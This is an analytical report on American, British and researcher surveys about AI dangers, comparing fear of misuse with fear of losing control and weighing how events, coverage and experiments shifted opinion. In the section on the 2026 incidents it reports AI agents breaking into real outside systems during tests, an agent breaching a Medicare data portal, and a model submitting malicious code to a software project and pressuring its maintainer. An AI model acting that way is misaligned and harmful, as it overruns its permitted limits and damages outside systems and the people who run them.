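Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 Americans through its online panel between April and August 2025. It found that 65% did not trust AI to be safe and 19% did. It also asked people to describe in their own words how AI is unsafe, then sorted the answers into 11 categories.

| Main reason people gave for calling AI unsafe | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
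| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Job losses and social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental impact | 2% |
| Education and cheating | 1% |

Civiqs left out the small group who saw no danger or weren't sure, and the shares add up to 100%. They are therefore best read as shares of the people who named a danger, not of all Americans.

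The largest category is mostly about AI that gets things wrong, for instance by inventing sources, so it is closer to operational risk than to misuse or loss of control. The third category is about weak oversight, though it sounds like loss of control. People in it complained that companies move too fast to chase profits, or asked who monitors the experts who write the software. Only the 8% who described AI becoming autonomous, which Civiqs also calls the "Terminator scenario", clearly fear machines that act alone. Malicious use was described by 14%, or 22% counting deepfakes and impersonation, which are also mostly deliberate. One respondent in the malicious-use group called the technology benign and blamed "humans with bad intentions".

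People's answers vary less when they rate risks from a list. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a probability-panel poll conducted with The Washington Post and Ipsos. The poll reached 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). Of these adults, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% of greater economic inequality, and 33% of extinction.

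The hacking question doesn't specify who directs the AI, so fear of hacking can't be counted simply as fear of misuse. Someone who imagines a criminal gang would give the same answer as someone who imagines an agent breaking into a bank without instructions. A few years earlier almost everyone would have pictured a human hacker, but that is less safe to assume in a month when rogue agents were in the news. Although this poll has one of the better samples of 2026, it can't be used to rank the two fears, because neither the hacking item nor the extinction item specifies whether a person or the AI itself is responsible.

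The 33% for extinction is also far below Quinnipiac's 73% two weeks earlier, but the two questions set different thresholds. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and its total includes 35% who were only somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are a closer match for people who see a high risk. Roughly a third of Americans seem to have this fear strongly, and about as many again have it mildly.

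In a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, far more people were also concerned about everyday harms than about extinction. Misinformation concerned 84%, personal privacy 83% and children's development 79%, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. About seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would cut jobs, and Gen Z was the most pessimistic.

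Keeping control of AI ranks much higher when pollsters ask what the government should do. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about the same share as for protecting workers. People can want this without expecting a catastrophe. "Under human control" also covers the milder worry about handing decisions to software, which is far more common than fear of extinction.

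Democrats and Republicans differ much more on some of these worries than on others. In the ABC News poll, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. Only 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The largest partisan gap was on inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans rated a high risk. When YouGov asked about AI's risks as a whole in September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

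The parties had barely differed on a related question in August 2025, when 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans told Civiqs that they didn't trust AI to be safe. The questions are too different to show how much of the gap opened after that. Republicans may distrust AI nearly as often as Democrats but less intensely, since "very serious" expresses stronger concern than a lack of trust.

Some worries also seem to vary with age. Among adults under 50, 67% saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI, five points above the average, according to ABC News. Among those under 30, 65% called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. But majorities of every age group saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses, so the broad order of worries probably doesn't vary much with age.

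### What AI researchers worry about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who know more about AI rank its dangers differently from the public. Their University College London survey invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. The respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom.

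Only 3% of survey respondents gave an answer about existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues take this as evidence that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people deploy it. They also argue that a few prominent people have given extinction more attention in public debate than the field as a whole would.

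In the survey, "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use, which could include a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much. Intentional harm is counted separately as "malicious use", but the two categories overlap, since the survey's example of misuse is a researcher who worries about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". The share who fear intentional harm is therefore probably between 10.6% and 20.5%. By comparison, 4.0% gave answers about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control. Adding these to the headline figure of 3% gives at most 7%, about the same as for jobs. The 3% alone leaves out some researchers who worry about control but didn't mention a catastrophe.

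Even so, more researchers worry about misuse than about loss of control, and some compared the two directly. One wrote that the problem wasn't a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but criminals, armed forces and greedy corporations using much less intelligent AI for their own benefit.

To compare researchers with the public, O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions that the Office for National Statistics had put to people in the UK in 2023. From the same list of possible harms, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was reduced social interaction for researchers and worse customer service for the public.

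The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Among the public, 36% saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared. A separate survey of 2,352 scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, also suggests that expertise makes people more hopeful about AI without making them much less worried. It found that 41% of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public.

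This comparison is weaker on the question of losing control. The public chose from a list, and only the researchers named their greatest worry in their own words, so no public figure can be compared with the 3%. The public survey was also British and a year older, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest. Only about 5% of the invited researchers completed the survey, and it isn't clear whether those who worry about extinction were more or less likely to reply. The researchers answered more than two years before the warnings about rogue agents that preceded Quinnipiac's poll, and they may have changed their minds since.

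### Does asking for one worry hide the second?

A question that asks only for someone's greatest worry doesn't measure their second-greatest. If 100 people all rank fraud first and runaway AI second, fraud gets 100% and runaway AI gets 0%, the same as if nobody had thought about runaway AI. Civiqs' results have this problem because it grouped people who mentioned several dangers under the one they expressed most strongly. O'Donovan and colleagues allowed up to three categories for each answer, but this helps only when people name more than one thing despite being asked for one.

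Longer conversations suggest the effect is considerable. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans up to 12 questions each about what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One in five raised long-term existential risk, compared with 29% who raised work and the economy and 21% who raised privacy. People who raised existential risk returned to it nearly six times each on average, while those who mentioned jobs tended to say less about them.

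That 20% is well above the 8% in Civiqs' survey. The difference may arise because some people rank this fear second, but there are other possible reasons. YouGov's respondents had agreed to chat with an AI, and YouGov notes that they don't represent the country. The interviewer also based its follow-up questions on earlier answers, so it may have encouraged people to say more about subjects they had mentioned only briefly. The theme includes the use of AI as a weapon as well as its escape from human control, so some of the 20% fear misuse.

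There is still a reasonable case for the single question, because people tend to agree that almost any danger on a list is concerning, and making them name one shows what they care about most. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for asking AI researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. They say this treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The open question is probably better for learning what researchers would work on first.

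The 3% figure for extinction is a poor guide to how many researchers take it seriously. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name disinformation, because it is happening now and extinction probably won't happen at all. Another with the same beliefs might name extinction because the stakes are so much higher. The 3% would include only the second researcher. The figure also depends on how finely O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. They used 51 categories, and even the most common one has only about a tenth of the answers.

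The order of the two fears looks more reliable than their size. The table gives ranges for misuse because the Civiqs figure depends on whether deepfakes count as misuse, and the figure from O'Donovan and colleagues depends on whether incorrect or inappropriate use does.

| Survey | Who answered, and how | People using AI to do harm | AI acting alone or escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults, choice of two | 52% | 33% |
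| Civiqs, August 2025 | US adults who named a danger, own words | 14–22% | 8% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | AI researchers, own words | 11–21% | up to 7%, including all existential risk |

The share of people who put autonomous AI first varies from 7% or less to 33%, but misuse leads every time, by a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 3. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the samples and categories differ so much. Still, misuse led even when people chose between only these two options, without competition from jobs, privacy and false information. If the public mainly feared runaway AI, that choice should have revealed it. Single-answer questions do seem to understate how many people fear losing control of AI, but there is little sign that they rank the two fears in the wrong order.

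A better survey would ask people to rate each fear separately, in matching words, before asking them to choose between the two. It would also specify whether a person is directing the AI in each case, so that an answer about hacking or extinction could count towards one fear or the other.

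## Events and news coverage that moved opinion

No AI event has moved opinion as visibly as Russia's invasion of Ukraine moved fear of nuclear war. Fear of AI clearly rose between early 2022 and mid-2023, but the release of ChatGPT, two public statements and a famous scientist's resignation from Google came too close together to separate their effects in polls. Fear also rose around the time of the rogue AI incidents of 2026, but general dislike of AI had grown before Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began disclosing its incidents that summer.

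### What would show that an event mattered

The best polling evidence that an event moved opinion comes from asking similar samples the same question shortly before and after it, with no other event in between that could explain the change. The longer the gap between polls, the more other explanations are possible.

Asking about an unrelated fear, such as asteroids, also helps. If fear of asteroids rises as much as fear of AI, people have probably become gloomier in general, or the second sample happens to include more worriers. The effect of the event is roughly (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁), where *A* is the share who fear the thing in the news, *C* is the share who fear something unrelated, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the event.

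YouGov's British list of extinction causes happened to meet this standard in early 2022. The share of people picking nuclear war rose from 43% in January to 61% after the invasion of Ukraine in late February, while the share picking AI stayed at 7%. Subtracting AI's change of zero from the 18-point rise for nuclear war gives an estimated effect of 18 points. Much of the increase lasted, with 55% still picking nuclear war in 2023.

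Polls can miss smaller effects. Two random samples of 1,000 people have to differ by more than four percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so an event could frighten one adult in thirty without producing a detectable change. Comparing people who followed a story with people who didn't doesn't solve the problem, because those who follow AI news probably differed from everyone else already.

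The table pairs some of the surveys taken closest before and after the main events. The British list and the American question about concern are from YouGov, and the unprompted answers are from the Existential Risk Observatory. The rows use different questions, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Event | What the survey measured | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine | Britons who picked nuclear war from a list | 43% | 61% | about 1 month |
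| ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 | Britons who picked AI from the same list | 7% | 17% | 15 months |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Americans who named AI unprompted | 7% | 12% | 4 months |
| Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, May 2023 | Americans concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 43% | 7 months |
| US election, November 2024 | Americans concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | 36% | 13 months |
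| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Americans who picked AI from a list | 16% | 12% | about 6 weeks |
| Rogue AI incidents, summer 2026 | Americans who named AI unprompted | 24% | 34% | about 8 months |

### 2014 to 2018: newspapers without polls

Newspaper coverage in these years is well documented, but there was hardly any repeated polling. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any hopes or concerns from a list. One listed concern was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

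The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. AI articles also became much more common after 2009, so regular readers would have come across the idea far more than three times as often. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years.

The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year. Because the data were sparse, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if one of the three workers saw the concern in it. They checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, where about one label in five was wrong. The exact size of the rise is therefore uncertain, though the direction is probably right. They also trained a classifier on the labelled paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. However, Reddit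 users aren't typical of the public, and some of them were presumably discussing the same news.

This trend began before Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking issued their warnings in late 2014. In 2009, the New York Times was already reporting that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". That debate took place around a meeting at Asilomar in California. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind it, so he later studied coverage that he had helped to generate. Musk and Hawking appear in the newspaper's 2015 coverage and may well have added to the rise. Their effect on public opinion is unknown, because Monmouth University's 2015 poll, in which 44% were worried about intelligent machines, came after their warnings and had no earlier wave for comparison.

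It is even harder to tell whether stories about misuse changed anyone's mind. Fast and Horvitz's list of concerns includes robot soldiers and lost jobs but not crime, fraud or political manipulation. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed other studies of coverage and found that the main negative themes were bias, job losses, loss of control and catastrophes such as war. Crime was not among them. Either journalists rarely connected crime with AI in those years, or researchers didn't think to look for it.

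The biggest misuse story of the period broke on 17 March 2018, when the Observer and the New York Times reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it for political targeting. It's not clear how many readers saw this as a story about AI rather than Facebook and privacy. A day later, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A pollster who had asked about AI on 16 March and again a week later could not have separated the effect of the misuse story from that of the software failure.

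Zhang and Dafoe's American survey took place three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but it was a single survey with nothing to compare it with. The share of Britons who picked AI from YouGov's list hardly changed between 2016 and January 2022, so nothing in between had a large and lasting effect on fear of extinction through AI. But that question would hardly pick up anger about political targeting. There is good evidence that coverage of loss of control grew in this period, but its effect on the public is a guess, as is the effect of Cambridge Analytica.

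### 2022 to 2023: a real rise with too many causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the pause letter, published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

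These warnings framed the danger differently. The pause letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Hinton talked about both bad actors using AI and systems becoming more intelligent than people. The extinction statement did not name a cause, so if it frightened people, it might have increased fear of either misuse or loss of control.

In Britain, the rise looks specific to AI, since no other cause on YouGov's list gained. People could pick only three causes, so AI may have gained picks that nuclear war lost as the shock of the invasion faded. The two don't seem to have competed much, though, since nuclear war gained 18 points in early 2022 without taking any from AI. YouGov linked the result to the extinction statement and the headlines about it. The survey came out within weeks of the statement, but the previous wave was from February 2022, before ChatGPT,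 so the rise could have happened at any point in between.

Monmouth's January 2023 poll of Americans found more worry about AI than its 2015 poll, but it took place before that spring's warnings, so the pause letter, Hinton and the statement could not have caused the increase. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but Monmouth had not asked for almost eight years, so worry may have risen before its release. Unprompted mentions of AI also rose a little between December 2022 and April 2023. That period included the pause letter, but also the release of GPT-4 and millions of people's first use of a chatbot.

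In this comparison, the May warnings show the least sign of having raised concern. YouGov asked Americans about AI ending the human race in April 2023, just before Hinton's resignation became public, and again in November. Concern was three points lower in November, which suggests that Hinton and the extinction statement did not cause lasting alarm. They may still have caused a scare in June that had worn off by the autumn, or stopped concern from falling further.

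The British government's AI Safety Summit, held in early November 2023, doesn't seem to have frightened people either. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday effects. Both figures had barely changed since earlier that year, although newspapers again carried many warnings about human extinction. YouGov published the result in the week of the summit, so some respondents may have answered before they saw much of this coverage.

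### How much coverage each fear received

News coverage could affect opinion through its volume or its framing. More coverage makes AI come to mind more easily, which matters most for open-ended survey questions, while framing suggests who or what is to blame.

Media attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT launched, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. They also used software to label the situation described in each of about 49,000 sentences, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic. After the launch, AI appeared more often alongside danger and risk, and articles centred more on experts and political leaders.

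Ryazanov and colleagues' "after" period ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement. Experts' larger role would be expected if the warnings, as well as ChatGPT, drove the change. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused it. They found their articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase somewhat, though probably by much less than a factor of ten.

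*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 English-language news articles that described some harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarised each harm and sorted it into one of seven categories. In American outlets, 37% of these articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31% covered malicious actors and misuse, and 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. An article could count in several categories. The share covering misuse was higher in Britain (38%) and Australia (39%).

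The 20% overstates how often loss of control came up, because that category also includes chatbots with weak safeguards and systems that don't work well. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries, ranks existential risk fifth of six kinds of harm overall, ahead of only environmental damage. So misuse gets more coverage than loss of control, just as more people choose it in polls. The news may shape people's fears, journalists may write about what their readers already worry about, or both may reflect how much more often misuse happens.

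"Misuse" in these articles often concerns politics rather than crime. Right-leaning American outlets covered the category most, in 43% of their articles, and some of those articles complained that the government was using AI to promote left-wing ideas. Left-leaning outlets covered it in 36% of theirs and worried about AI spreading far-right material. Allaham and colleagues found very few articles about terrorists using AI to get advice on biological weapons. Readers of either kind of outlet might come to fear that political opponents, rather than hackers, will misuse AI.

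In YouGov's surveys between 2023 and September 2026, liberals became more afraid of extinction from AI than conservatives. Framing in partisan media is so far a poor explanation for this trend. When right-leaning outlets covered the safety of AI systems, they focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets focused on flaws such as weak safeguards. If people had absorbed the framing of their own side's media, conservatives would have become the more fearful group. However, the coverage data end in October 2024, and left-leaning outlets may have changed their emphasis since.

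People disagree more fundamentally about what AI is. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. Two of the three main debates they identified are whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They also found that people struggle to decide who is responsible when AI affects society. A break-in by an AI agent looks like negligence by whoever used or built it if AI is a tool, but like the start of losing control if AI has a mind of its own. The incidents of 2026 gave journalists material for both interpretations.

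### 2024 to 2025: elections, hackers and a bestseller

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Stories about political deepfakes continued through that year's elections. These deepfakes were clear cases of misuse, but pollsters didn't regularly ask people about their fear of misuse. Concern about extinction fell seven points between November 2023 and December 2024, but people may still have worried about deepfakes, since they can fear misuse without fearing extinction.

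Rethink Priorities' question about general worry is a better test, because a voter alarmed by deepfakes should also be more worried about AI overall. Worry barely changed between its surveys in the summer of 2024, before the American presidential election, and in early 2025, after it. The last months of the campaign therefore had no lasting effect large enough for these surveys to detect, though many voters may already have been worried by the summer. YouGov found more concern about deepfakes in the spring of 2025, but unrelated worries, such as declining creativity, grew by similar amounts, which suggests a general change in mood.

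In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. No repeated survey question about AI and hacking covers that month, and answers to other questions about AI changed little around it. YouGov (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, not significantly different from September 2025. In June 2025, 47% expected AI to have negative effects on society, and YouGov (2026) found the same share in March 2026. The news may have worried people about security, but it did not turn them against AI in general.

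*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. It is entirely about loss of control, and argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. YouGov ran list surveys of Americans in August 2025 and about six weeks later, probably before and after the book came out, and the share who picked AI fell between them. The second survey's questions about the Rapture could have hidden a small effect of the book, but a large one is unlikely.

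Unprompted mentions of AI rose between April 2024 and December 2025, but only a loose match in timing links the rise to the book. Those twenty months also included a great deal of progress in AI and a general souring of opinion that started before September 2025. Supporters of the book could still cite the rise, since a much-discussed book should affect answers to an unprompted question first.

### The rogue AI incidents and the call to slow down in 2026

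The public learned about most of the 2026 incidents weeks or months after they happened, so the date of disclosure matters more for opinion than the date of the incident.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two days later, Anthropic began disclosing incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed four. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks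 recklessly, but had not tried to hide anything.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

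In July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Ortutay and Sanders write that the aim was to give government regulation time to catch up.

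People regained control each time, so none of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense. But in the September call, the people who run the companies interpreted them in a frightening way.

Pollsters responded quickly, but mostly with new questions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These figures are high, but without earlier results from the same questions, they can't show that opinion changed. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its results to "a series of warnings" that week, but this shows only that the poll and the warnings coincided.

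The best evidence that news coverage had an effect is the latest rise in unprompted mentions of AI when people are asked about extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's report attributes the rise to heavy media attention during the "rogue AI summer" and to faster progress in AI, but presents this as a personal impression. The media explanation is plausible, because repeated news about disobedient agents should bring AI to mind. But many other things could explain a rise over the eight-month gap, including the progress in AI.

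Some people still think of older stories first. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed about the late-September AP-NORC poll, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about machines turning on people, he brought up the 1984 film *Terminator* and said people relate to it.

### Dislike of AI rose before the disclosures

Much of the turn against AI came before the incidents were disclosed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on an annual survey with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Semafor had covered this result by 29 July, a day after the employees' letter and a day before Anthropic's first disclosure. The interviews must have taken place before then, so neither the letter nor Anthropic's incidents can have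 caused the rise.

Other polls had similar results. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The same poll found that a growing number saw AI doing more harm than good in their daily lives. Pew Research Center's finding that young adults had become warier comes from interviews in June.

| 2026 | Event | Poll result |
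|---|---|---|
| March | | 70% expect fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University) |
| April | | 45% are concerned that AI will end the human race, up from 36% in December 2024 (YouGov) |
| May | | 71% say AI is developing too fast (YouGov (2026)) |
| By 29 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July | 39% say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 (Gallup) |
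| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic discloses four incidents | |
| September | Company leaders call for a slowdown | 64% say AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) |
| By 16 October | OpenAI has published 19 cases | |

Worry about jobs seems to explain more of the rise in negative views than worry about rogue agents does. Gallup found the largest increase in negative views among adults under 30, from 36% to 47% in a year. In that group, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults had already become more negative the year before, when older Americans were still becoming more positive about AI.

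Opinion had also been at its 2026 level in 2023, when 40% told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. It improved for two years and then fell back. Concern about AI ending the human race followed much the same path, and it may largely follow how people feel about AI overall. That concern had returned almost to its earlier level nearly four months before Anthropic's first disclosure.

The desire to slow down also predated the summer. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll of late September. The difference doesn't prove that the desire weakened, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability sample. But a lower figure in September would be surprising if the incidents and the leaders' call had produced a surge of support for slowing down.

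The gap between the parties was wider in the later poll. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats still said so, but only about half of Republicans did. A difference in polling methods would probably have affected both parties. Republicans may have followed President Trump, who had publicly opposed a slowdown. If so, the leaders' call may have made support for a slowdown more partisan. Two polls from different companies are weak evidence for this, but YouGov's long-run figures also show concern about extinction rising among liberals and not among conservatives. Both groups heard about the same incidents, so the incidents alone can't explain why only one group changed.

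The incidents may still have given people who already disliked AI a more specific reason to fear it, which a general question about harm and good would not measure. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its poll of 18 to 21 September. To test for this effect of the incidents, a pollster would need to check whether fear of AI acting on its own rose more after July than dislike of AI in general.

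The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel may be able to do part of this, because it completed a survey wave in June and July, around the time of the first disclosures. An autumn wave would follow only a few months later, but it still couldn't separate the effects of the employees' letter, the incidents and the leaders' call, which all came within about seven weeks.

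## Experiments on what changes people's minds

Polls can rarely isolate the effect of a news story, but an experiment can if researchers randomly choose who reads it. In the largest such experiment on AI risk, stories about AI causing a catastrophe made people take that danger more seriously but did not make them worry less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) surveyed 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risk, immediate harms or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York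 Times so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, in points on each scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

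| What people rated | Survey and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
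| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A rise of 0.28 is modest, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale, but it came from five headlines.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value for June was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, though a small one is possible. In June, people also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

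### Whose attention might be diverted

The idea that talk of extinction is a distraction became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article defending discussion of existential risk, quotes a Nature editorial from that year that called such narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords later warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

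Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle whether talk of extinction distracts from serious current harms, because critics who say it does are often talking about institutions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes their complaint as being that such talk distracts regulators, academics and funders. A survey respondent can give two dangers the highest rating, but a funder can't spend the same grant on both, and legislators have limited time. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, therefore goes too far in citing the results as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

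Newspapers have limited space too. An extinction story may replace one about biased hiring software, and readers then never learn about the software. The experiment's control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group doesn't measure this loss.

The institutional version of the claim isn't established either. Bristow and colleagues note that people who worry about extinction sometimes dispute that their cause gets more than its share of resources. Both camps also support many of the same policies, and a regulator who hires staff to test AI systems for dangerous abilities might well have the same staff test for bias. Showing a diversion would require evidence about budgets, hearings and research grants. Hoes described the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present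 problems. The experiments are fairly good evidence that she is right, at least about the public.

### Before and after a book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

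Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report anonymous surveys of attendees taken just before and just after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Of these, half worked outside academia, 15% were retired and only four were undergraduates. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the average midpoint of their chosen ranges rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

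| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

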